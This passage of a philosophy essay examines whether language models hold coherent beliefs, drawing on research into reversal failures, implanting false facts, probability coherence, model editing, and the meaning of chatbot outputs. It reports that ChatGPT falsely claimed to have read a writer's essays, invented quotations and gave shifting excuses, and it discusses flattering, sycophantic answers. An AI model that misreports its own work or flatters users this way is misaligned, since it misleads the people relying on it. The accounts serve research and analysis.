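Now suppose the model's credence that the museum is *not* open on Mondays is 0.40. The two credences add up to 1.15 instead of 1. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow this, because a definition that forced the total to be 1 would hide any incoherence. They also warn that the formula measures only "revealed belief". If a model had learned to lie, the formula would give it a high credence in things it didn't accept.

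The last method uses activations, the numbers that pass through the model's network as it processes a sentence. Researchers record the activations for many sentences that they know to be true or false, and train a small classifier, or probe, to tell the two groups apart, which they can then apply to new sentences. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds a category for sentences that are neither true nor false, such as one that places an invented city in an invented country. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers need to check its readings against what the model does.

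### Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure now known as the reversal curse. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of Tom Cruise. Models that had learned that his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often failed to identify him as her son, and larger models had the same problem. This consequence is very obvious, so missing it looks like a clear failure to meet the first part of Haugeland's condition.

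Later experiments suggest a different diagnosis. The models may have learned the words in one order, rather than failed to understand how "mother of" is related to "child of". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled data to separate these explanations and found evidence that word order was the problem. When the training text included both orders, models did almost equally well in both directions.

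But right answers in both directions don't show that a model derives one from the other. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models whose training had largely overcome the curse. Their activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, which suggests that the models had stored the two separately. Block's conversation machine would similarly answer correctly in both directions, because it has each answer stored separately.

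A fair test must also use only valid inferences. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the names in a sentence doesn't always produce a valid inverse. If Ann admires Tom, it doesn't follow that Tom admires Ann, and a model that drew that conclusion would be wrong.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

Testing whether a language model can combine two facts is difficult. A model that correctly names the country that hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may have combined her birth year with the host of that year's Games, or it may have produced "the United States" because that country often appears near her name. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions where the person and the answer might have appeared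 together in the training text.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by using invented facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on separate statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models could repeat each fact, but they did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born. Most of their answers were right when they could first write out that Russ's spouse is Hay.

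The researchers suggest that the model has to use "Hay" both as the result of looking up Russ's spouse and as the input for looking up a birthplace. Training on separate facts may not prepare the model to use its own result as an input. Once it has written "Hay", however, the name is part of the text it reads. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies that fit this explanation, in which models found the connecting name internally but later stages of processing often failed to use it.

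The failure wasn't universal even in 2024. Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer immediately if both facts had appeared in one training document or were in the prompt (the text the user supplies). It was also right about 20% of the time when it had learned one fact in its original training and the other from the researchers. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are the smallest of the models whose size is public, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) each.

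Having the facts in the prompt doesn't always help a small model. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a question might give three people's birth years, match each of them with another person born in the same year, and ask when one of those other people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The best model with up to 8 billion parameters was right only about 50% of the time, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of its advantage over guessing. These models had only general training on text and answered without reasoning first, so we can't infer from this result how well the leading models of 2026 do when they reason before answering.

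How coherent we judge a model to be depends greatly on whether it reasons in writing. Haugeland asked that obvious consequences be "relatively easy to evoke", and asking a model to think step by step is an easy way to evoke them. We wouldn't deny that Joe believed his friend's birthday was on Wednesday just because he had to consider another fact before he saw that his evening was taken. The experiments with Russ and Hay show that a model may have two facts and the ability to combine them, but not combine them unless it writes something down. An interpreter should therefore expect more gaps in a model's immediate answers than in its considered ones.

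### Baking at 450 degrees

A model that has read that Paris is in France has probably also read most of what follows from it, so stating those consequences doesn't show that it inferred them. Researchers can get around this by implanting a false fact and checking whether its consequences appear. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false facts. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's decision in 2022, and others absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In the main method, another model wrote textbook passages, news articles and other documents that took the fact for granted. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages.

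One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers tested its effects with three kinds of task:

- Practical work, such as writing the code for a smart oven.
- Questions about direct consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries.
- Rough estimates that depend on the fact only indirectly, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment.

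For most of the false facts, the model usually gave answers consistent with them, though the absurd ones had less effect on practical work. The false law of gravity even changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

This is much better evidence of inference than a correct answer about Paris, but it isn't conclusive. The documents drew on a detailed description of a world where the fact was true, and that description could include the fact's implications, so the documents may have stated some of the consequences the model seemed to infer. Estimates of maintenance budgets are less open to this objection than questions about oven temperatures.

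Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single model that would accept any fact in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document, and tested it on facts that weren't in the training data. On simple questions, the original model's "belief rate" was 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised it to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on false facts from two public collections.

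The starting figure is low largely because an answer counted towards the belief rate only if the model used the fact without attributing it to the prompt. The original model often used the fact, but nearly always attributed it to the prompt. Those answers still drew consequences from the fact. Similarly, a person who says "According to your notes, the shop is shut, so we should go tomorrow" has drawn an obvious consequence without committing herself to the notes. The training mainly changed what the model presented as its own view.

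### Fetching the key

Language models can also act as agents. A program carries out the actions that the model writes and reports the results, and the model then chooses what to do next. If an agent fails at a task, it may lack the necessary skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Only the second kind of failure suggests that the goal has too little influence on what the agent does.

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it has been given. For example, a model might be able to count the coins in a jar accurately but, when asked to find the fullest of ten jars, count only two and guess. Poor counting can't explain that result. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed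 by this measure. The tested models were the leading ones of early 2025, and their scores may not hold for later models.

A model can score below the maximum and still have goals. Haugeland's condition requires solutions only to suitably simple problems, and many people would stop after the fifth jar. The method is useful because it compares the model's performance with its own abilities. Without that comparison, an interpreter can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak goal or a lack of skill.

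*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to Haugeland's idea of subsidiary goals. Its tests include such goals, which it calls instrumental goals, like fetching a key to open a door. The agent coped well with these and with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally difficult. But irrelevant things that looked like goals influenced it.

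The same study trained probes on the agent's activations before and after it reasoned, to test whether the activations carried information about the goal. The probes substitute for the trace that the General Problem Solver printed, but they are less direct because they show only that the information is available.

In tests like these, the researchers set the goal. Success is evidence that a model can take means to an end, but it is little evidence about whether the model has a stable ranking of ends. An agent could fetch every key and still have circular preferences, like Maurice's about where to go on holiday.

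### Fourteen bets on a share price

Researchers can use probabilities to test exactly how well a model's commitments fit together. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed fifteen models sixty days of returns on a share and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 2^4 − 2 = 14 events, leaving out the impossible one and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

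In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a share's price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833. Suppose the model had to buy and sell bets at these prices, where each bet pays £1 if the event happens. Someone could buy the first two from it for 78.33p and sell it the third for 81.67p. If the price falls or rises slightly, he collects £1 and pays out £1. Otherwise, no bet pays. He keeps 3.34p whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book.

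Andrews and Sarkar divide the profit by the total stake, here three bets of £1, and get about 0.011. This number also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Lowering the third probability by 0.011 and raising the other two by the same amount would make them coherent, and any other correction would have to change at least one probability by at least that much.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The first model's answers were typically 0.2 percentage points from coherence, and the second's about 20. The rest, including 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came in between, so the newest models weren't the most coherent. The more coherent models also tended to forecast better, but coherence doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Someone who was certain that every share would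 rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent but would forecast badly.

When the researchers then asked GPT-OSS-120B about all fourteen events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model could evidently make its probabilities fit together, but didn't when asked about the events separately. Cherniak expected something similar of people, whose active beliefs have to meet a higher standard than the ones they aren't thinking about. But the test is harder for the model, because a person who answers related questions on different days can usually remember some of her earlier answers.

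Incoherence rose, by contrast, when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that her phone battery was at 70%. Some remarks increased it about tenfold. Chance doesn't explain much of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were the same in all five trials.

Both results concern how the researchers asked the question, but a charitable interpreter should treat them differently. In the Linda problem, a change of wording could change what people took the question to mean, so an apparent error might have been a sensible answer to another question. A remark about coffee doesn't change what "a small fall" means, so a better translation can't remove the inconsistency. The interpreter has to count it as a real weakness, although the weakness is in how the model uses an ability it has.

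*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes separate tests of whether a model gives the same event the same probability under different descriptions, whether it gives a narrower event no higher a probability than a wider one that includes it, and whether its probabilities for a complete set of alternatives add up to 1. A model could pass the last test by doing arithmetic but fail the first because it responded to the wording rather than the event.

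A model can also pass by committing itself to very little. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) examines whether models answer yes when asked if a conclusion follows from some premises, and when asked if its negation does. It measures incoherence as the amount by which the two probabilities of answering yes add up to more than 1. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 give a violation of 0.3. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.1 give none, but the model has committed itself to almost nothing, so the paper also reports the total. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) similarly warns that a system is coherent but useless if it assigns 1/3 to each of three labels, and 2/3 to each label's negation, whatever it is asked.

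*Beyond Calibration* also mentions that GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to almost exactly 1, and suggests that larger models, or models that reason before answering, may do better than the one it tested with reasoning switched off. But negation is one of the easiest relations to get right. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when their questions linked two shares or several days.

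Evidence from activations supports much the same conclusion. Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models released in 2024 and 2025 on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They used a probe to estimate probabilities for single statements and for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". At most 0.21% of the pairs they examined were exactly coherent, but the typical adjustment needed to make them coherent was only 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. Some of this incoherence may come from the probe, which estimates each probability separately.

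### Changing one fact

Developers who want to correct a single fact without retraining a model can use model editing, which changes some of the model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, doubt that this produces anything like a rational change of mind. The model has learned to predict tokens from a fixed body of text, and its trainers have rewarded its answers according to a fixed set of judgements. Neither process obviously teaches it to work out what else should change when it learns something new.

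The same researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose consistency they controlled. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's probabilities reflected how incoherent the text was, but that the edited model fell far short of an ideal Bayesian agent, which adjusts all its probabilities exactly as new evidence requires. The first result makes any inconsistent answer harder to interpret, because a model that has learned from people who disagree may give conflicting answers when it has learned accurately from them.

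More recent editing methods have the same trouble. *SUIT* (2025) reports what happened after 100 separate edits with a method called AlphaEdit. The table uses an invented edit, "Tom's mother is Ann", to illustrate the kinds of question:

| Question after the edit | What the model has to connect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Thomas's mother? | Thomas is another name for Tom | 100% |
| Where was Tom's mother born? | A further fact about Ann | 48% |
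| Who is Ann's child? | What "mother" implies | 21% |
| Who is the mother of Mary's husband? | Mary's husband is Tom | 0% |

The edit reliably changed the answer about Tom, whatever name the question used for him, but many answers about obvious consequences were wrong. Even these scores may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) found that in its version of this test, the edited sentence already contained the answers to 31.9% of the questions about consequences, so a model could get those right by copying.

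A new fact helps a model more when it is in the prompt than when it is edited into the model's parameters. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.44 on the test when a program looked up the new fact and put it in the prompt, but only 0.14 to 0.17 after three kinds of editing. This fits the results about Russ and Hay, where the model also did better with both facts in its context. It suggests that the poor scores are partly due to the editing methods and don't measure how well models can draw consequences.

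Editing can also change too much, which breaks AGM's rule of giving up no more than necessary. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updating one fact turned some correct answers into wrong ones up to five links away. Among the models it compared, the larger ones had more of these distant errors.

### Under challenge

A model is more likely to resolve a contradiction when someone points it out. Slocum and colleagues had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, debate models that had been given a false fact, spending four turns arguing against the fact and pointing out contradictions it caused. Models that had only read the fact in their prompt often gave it up, but models trained on thousands of documents mostly kept it, except for some of the absurd facts, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent.

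More reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason in writing, and asked it to look for conflicts with the rest of its knowledge. Its support for the false facts did not consistently decline, even when it wrote up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case, it acknowledged that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes and still settled on 450°F. It rarely changed a view it had adopted early in its reasoning. Written reasoning therefore helps models draw consequences much more reliably than it helps them question their premises.

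A model can hold a false belief without contradicting itself. If it holds that cakes bake at 450°F and dismisses advice to the contrary as mistaken, it has removed the inconsistency, though it has dropped the wrong commitment. The model with the false law of gravity is a clearer failure. It used the law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. Each answer makes sense alone, and which one the model gives seems to depend on the kind of question. Its beliefs look fragmented, as Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street were before he compared them.

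The debates don't quite reproduce that comparison, because these models faced an opponent arguing against a belief that researchers had planted. A test closer to the full transparency Worsnip describes would show a model two of its own conflicting answers and then ask it to act on the matter.

Dies and colleagues studied how beliefs that models had acquired in ordinary training respond to pressure. They call a belief stable if the model would keep it given most of the other things it doesn't reject. For example, if a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is less stable. The researchers paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a user object to each belief three times. In each of the three subjects, the less stable beliefs moved more on average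 in 10 of the 12 models, but the differences were small. At the 95% confidence level, the less stable beliefs moved more in 11 of the 36 comparisons and less in one, and the other 24 were inconclusive.

A model that gives way to an objection may have noticed a conflict among its commitments, or it may only have learned that users like agreement. Sutradhar and Roger's test has the same ambiguity, since their simulated user first asks whether the model is sure and then claims that authoritative sources disagree. To distinguish the two explanations, an interpreter would have to compare how the model responds to bare insistence and to a good argument. If only the argument changed the model's answer, she would have reason to think that the model was responding to the conflict rather than to the user.

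## Does coherence show that a language model's outputs have meaning?

In June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which ChatGPT gave way to her objections without becoming more accurate. She had given it links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. It called the first one "stunning", though it hadn't retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word," and quoted lines she had never written. After further complaints, it admitted that it had trouble opening essays on one website but said it could usually read those on another, though it hadn't read those either.

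These replies fit together well as conversation. They answer Guinzburg's questions, and ChatGPT withdrew claims when she showed they were false. An interpreter might take this coherence as a sign of meaning, but should distinguish three questions: whether "I am actually reading them" has its ordinary meaning, whether ChatGPT meant anything by it, and whether ChatGPT believed it.

### Luke and the ants

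In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) use Guinzburg's conversation to argue that the sentence has its ordinary meaning. If it had no meaning, it couldn't be false, so we couldn't criticise ChatGPT's output as untrue.

This leaves the question of how a program's words could come to be about anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine some ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They also imagine that Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends you a message with the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this.

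Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, since that one false sentence may be all he has ever read about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain that he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. A language model's words also come from texts with this kind of history, so the model's isolation from the world need not prevent the words from referring.

On this view, coherence has little to do with what words refer to. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where a different liquid fills the rivers and looks and tastes just like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have drawn the same inferences from the word "water", but the word referred to a different liquid on each planet. Perhaps a speaker must be able to draw some of the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, to belong to the linguistic community. Mandelkern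 and Linzen reply that this should be the easy part for a language model, which mainly learns how words are connected with each other.

They leave open whether a model belongs to the community. To show that isolation alone wouldn't exclude it, they describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has only a screen for exchanging messages with the outside world. If Izzy learned to use it well, most people would count him as a speaker and take his "Peano" to refer to Peano. But one of Izzy's messages is "Get me out of here!", and a critic can say that we count him as a speaker because we assume he has something to say.

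### Which bat is in the window?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make this criticism in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," because she thinks she has seen a small flying mammal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita has said something false, which suggests that her intention determines which kind of bat she is talking about. They hold that a model has no such intentions, so there is no fact about what its word "bat" means.

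They extend the argument to all words, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages and only the speaker's attitudes connect it with one of them. On this view, a model's output has only "ersatz meaning", which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, had already proposed an account based on make-believe. Such pretence can be useful. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) compares it with telling a friend to look at Orion's belt, which helps her find three real stars even though there is no real belt.

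Stone and Stojnić reply that even a person's words can mean something the person didn't intend. A quiz contestant who means to say "cats" may say by mistake, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Her sentence is false, and she loses the point. Similarly, a doctor may mean to text his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," but send the message to a nurse, who then tests a patient. The nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

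In their view, which word a speaker has produced depends on which stored item the process of speaking selected, and on that item's history. Something similar happens in a language model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model encodes both words spelled "bat" in the same way, but that is true only at the start of processing. The representation changes as the model processes the surrounding words, and there is good evidence that models distinguish the senses of words in this way. A model also doesn't need to take part in our conventions. We can treat a chess program's outputs as chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

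The examples of slips are inconclusive, because the contestant and the doctor usually do mean what they say. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could hold that a word needs some background of intention, even if it doesn't need an intention behind every use. But the people who wrote a model's training texts provide such a background for its output. Its sentences are more like entries in an atlas than trails in the sand, because the model's choice of words depends on theirs.

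Coherence still helps to determine what some sentences mean. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, but to Stanley if the sentence compares two similar acts. Stone and Stojnić argue that conventions about how sentences connect, rather than intentions, determine the referent in such cases. So "them" in ChatGPT's reply refers to Guinzburg's essays because the reply answers a question about those essays.

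### Getting a message across

None of this settles whether ChatGPT meant anything by what it wrote. On Paul Grice's 1957 account, a speaker means something if she intends to affect her audience's thoughts, partly by getting them to recognise that intention. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Developers train them to produce text that people will rate highly, and this training need not favour conveying any particular message. Suppose a user asks, "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P." A flattering system that has been rewarded for saying "yes" might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. The "yes" makes no sense in the second answer.

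Coherence is more relevant here than it was to the meaning of sentences. An intention to convey something is a goal, so it should lead to subsidiary goals. If a woman tells a friend that the museum shuts at four, and he then says he will arrive at five, she will tell him again in other words. A system that reliably corrected misunderstandings, including ones unlike any in its training data, would give us some reason to say that it was trying to get a message across. In Guinzburg's conversation, ChatGPT did nearly the opposite, changing its story several times while still sounding eager to please.

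For some purposes, it may not matter much whether a language model's outputs have meaning. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) explains that some philosophers tie assertion to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. An enthusiast could concede that language models only "quasi-assert" and still hold that people can learn from them in much the same way. For example, someone who wants to know when a museum closes needs a reliable answer, whether or not anyone meant it.

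### Why a toaster can't be irrational

The question of belief raises a difficulty about what inconsistency shows. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because she falls short of norms that apply to her. A toaster is arational, because the norms don't apply to it at all. They argue that a language model trained only to predict text is arational too:

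1. A belief is defective if it is false. (Imagining is different, since there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are a head chef.)
2. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse.
3. So none of the model's internal states is a belief, even if some of them represent the world.

Such a model's task doesn't require it to be coherent either. If its training texts contradict one another, the model performs the task well by reproducing the contradiction.

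Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states can acquire the function of being true, and may then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think this could also happen if developers connected the model to the world through a camera, or chose the original training texts because they were true. It wouldn't be enough for the texts to be true by luck.

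A system that aims at truth also has reason to be coherent. The model in the earlier example had a credence of 0.75 that a museum is open on Mondays and 0.40 that it isn't. We can measure the inaccuracy of these credences with the Brier score, where lower is better. For each sentence, we square the difference between the credence and the truth value (1 if the sentence is true, 0 if it is false), then add up the results.

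| Credences for "open" and "not open" | Score if the museum is open | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.40 | 0.2225 | 0.9225 |
| 0.675 and 0.325 | 0.21125 | 0.91125 |

The coherent pair in the second row is more accurate whether or not the museum is open. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are. So a model that aims at truth can detect a fault in its incoherent credences before it can identify which of them is wrong.

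If Hofweber and colleagues are right, coherence alone doesn't show that a model has beliefs. A model trained only to predict texts that happened to agree with each other might never contradict itself, but it would still be arational. A model trained for truthfulness could contradict itself and be irrational, and being irrational requires having beliefs. Haugeland starts from the pattern of a system's outputs, whereas Hofweber and colleagues start from the goal of its training.

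Their second premise is open to question. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that natural selection favours leaving descendants rather than believing truths, but people still track the truth in many areas as a by-product. If the aim of the process that shaped us decided what counts as a defect, a false belief that helped us reproduce would not be defective. One could reply that human beliefs acquired the function of being true because true beliefs were often useful to our ancestors. But true representations may also be useful for predicting text, so by the same reasoning a model could have beliefs without being trained for truthfulness.

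The further training isn't aimed purely at truth, either. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Raters also reward what they like, and Stone and Stojnić attribute the flattery in chatbots' answers to this. A single round of training may therefore push a model towards truth on some subjects and towards agreement on others. If so, the norms of belief might apply more clearly to some of its states than to others.

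Even when the norms of rationality apply, an inconsistent answer may simply reflect disagreement in the training texts. Researchers can therefore call it irrational only if they have controlled how consistent those texts were.

### What would a belief inside a model look like?

Herrmann and Levinstein set aside what the training was for, and ask what an internal state would have to do to count as belief-like. They doubt that the usual methods of measuring belief work on models. Ramsey could offer someone a bicycle if it rained, but a model can't collect a prize and may not want one. On the other hand, researchers can read every number inside a model, change some of them, and see what happens. Suppose they find a pattern that seems to mark sentences as true or false. It has to meet four conditions:

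- **Accuracy.** It should mostly mark true sentences as true, at least on subjects that the model has had a good chance to learn about.
- **Coherence.** The marks should fit together, so that the model doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity.** The same pattern should mark truth across different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- **Use.** The model should use the marks to decide what to write.

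A pattern can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have nothing that meets these conditions. If so, they think it wouldn't be very useful to talk about a model's beliefs.

The list shows why coherence alone isn't enough. Suppose a model marked each sentence as true or false in a particular novel. If the novelist had been careful, the marks would be coherent, but they would record only what is true in the story. The condition of use matters just as much, because without it the marks could be like a warehouse robot's record that is never used.

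Accuracy is harder to accept as a requirement for belief. A model trained on false text could have many false beliefs, as could a person whom everyone had deceived. The requirement makes more sense as a check on the researchers' work, because if a pattern they identify marks "Paris is in France" as false, they have probably found the wrong pattern.

### Cheap beliefs and full-blown minds

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2026) says that the models we talk to are at least "quasi-agents". On his view, quasi-interpretivism, a system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining. This lets us discuss a model's quasi-beliefs without first settling whether they are also beliefs, or whether the model has a mind.

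By this definition, coherent behaviour is excellent evidence of quasi-beliefs, because it is what makes a system interpretable. But a system can easily have quasi-beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turned people's remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about those people. The post argues that we must eventually find out whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. The worry is more serious for interpretivism proper, which holds that being interpretable in this way is all there is to having a mind. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. For instance, Block's conversation machine would count as believing whatever it seemed to believe.

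Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further than Chalmers. Stone and Stojnić report that Cappelen and Dever defend the "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions, has beliefs and wants things. People make sense of chatbots by attributing all these attitudes to them, and Cappelen and Dever think the results are so reliable that philosophers should be slow to distrust them. They think that if our theories imply that only humanlike creatures can have attitudes, we should change the theories.

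Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what an intention would be if ChatGPT had one. Guinzburg's conversation presents a further problem. If ChatGPT believed that it was reading her essays, it is hard to say why, since it hadn't opened them. If it was lying, we need a purpose that explains both the lie and the half-true confession that followed. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT produced the kinds of thing an obliging reader would write. A defender could answer that people also give sincere but false accounts of what they have just done, and that one bad conversation doesn't outweigh millions of good ones.

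*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats this as partly a question of evidence. It asks whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to best explain them, and finds models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Better evidence may not end the dispute, though. In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner trace such disagreements to older ones about the nature of language and cognition.

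### Borrowed coherence

A sceptic can accept that a model's answers fit together and deny that the model deserves the credit. The answers may be coherent because the people who wrote the training texts were. Or the model may be playing a character, such as a helpful assistant, whose opinions fit together as a well-written character's do. These explanations lead us to expect different results:

| Test | Coherence from the training texts | Coherence from a character | Commitments of the system's own |
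|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns a new fact whose consequences nobody has written down | It misses most of the consequences | It draws those that the character would draw | It draws the obvious ones |
| The training texts disagree | Its answers divide roughly as the texts do | It takes the character's side | It takes one side or says it is unsure, and its related answers fit |
| A user asks it to play someone with opposite views | It reproduces what such people have written | The old views disappear | The old views still guide whatever isn't part of the act |

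The experiments with implanted facts are a version of the first test. They are evidence against the simplest form of the training-text explanation, at least where the documents didn't state the consequences that the model drew. For the second test, researchers need to arrange the disagreements in the training texts in advance.

Borrowing coherence isn't a defect in itself. Hofweber and colleagues remark that people learn from a world without contradictions, which is why our beliefs ought to be consistent. We also get many of our beliefs from other people's books. It matters more whether the system can keep its commitments coherent in cases the texts didn't cover.

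The third test is the most useful for detecting a character. An actor playing a flat-earther still relies on an ordinary map to get home. Suppose we ask a model to write letters as a flat-earth traveller and to plan a real flight from Santiago to Sydney for the person who will post them. On a common flat-earth map, with the North Pole at the centre, the two cities are more than twice as far apart as they really are. If the model allows the right amount of time for the flight, it is still planning on the basis of a round earth while it plays the traveller. If it uses the flat-earth distance, the character's beliefs are guiding its real plans too.

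A sceptic might reply that the competent travel planner is just another character the model is playing, and that every such test will only uncover one more. But an actor has a life off stage, with opinions that may conflict with the part. If a model never stopped playing the planner, and the planner's views controlled everything it did, it would be hard to say what those views lacked that real ones have. The character explanation would then be more a suggestion about whose beliefs these are than a reason to deny that there are any.

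### Two conversations about tomatoes

Suppose one person asks a chatbot whether to keep tomatoes in the fridge. It answers yes, tells her to buy enough for a week, and suggests a shelf for them. Someone else asks the same question, and the chatbot answers no, tells him to buy a few at a time, and recommends a bowl on the table. Each conversation makes sense, but the two contradict each other, and neither person told the chatbot anything that would explain the difference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that the randomness in how a model selects words can produce such conflicts. Once the chatbot has answered yes or no, the rest of the conversation follows from that answer.

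Whether anything here is incoherent depends on what we are interpreting. We could interpret the model's weights (its parameters), which were the same in both conversations and made both answers possible. If the model says yes six times in ten, we could give it a credence of about 0.6 and call it undecided rather than inconsistent. But an undecided adviser would normally say so, and neither person heard any doubt. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, adds that a bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. He thinks belief is closely connected with behaviour, so the word "belief" fits these larger systems better.

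Another candidate is the single conversation. Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than to the model or the hardware. On this view, two quasi-agents disagree about tomatoes, and each is coherent. This fits the way a model reconciles its commitments within a conversation, since Herrmann and Levinstein note that it begins each new conversation in the same state and remembers nothing of earlier ones. The drawback is that the view implies a huge number of short-lived quasi-agents. If a user asks for a second version of an answer and gets the opposite one, the conversation splits into two, and so does its quasi-agent.

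The third candidate is the character, the friendly assistant who appears in both conversations. We might say that it contradicts itself, as Arthur Conan Doyle's stories do when they put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder and later in his leg. Readers usually treat the position of the wound as something the stories never settled, rather than concluding that Watson was confused about his own body. We could treat the assistant's view of tomatoes in the same way.

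Haugeland's condition offers a way to choose which system holds the commitments. As with David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street, commitments belong to one system if it can bring them together and resolve their conflicts. If we paste the first conversation about tomatoes into the second, the chatbot may notice the conflict and change its advice, but the woman who bought a week's supply won't learn of the change. The conversation is therefore the better choice of system for advice about tomatoes.

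We can attribute some other commitments to the model as a whole. If its answers place Paris in France in every conversation and every role, there is nothing to reconcile. The unit we interpret could also extend beyond a single conversation. If a chatbot kept notes from one conversation and consulted them in the next, it could have both pieces of advice about tomatoes available, and an interpreter could see whether it tried to reconcile them.
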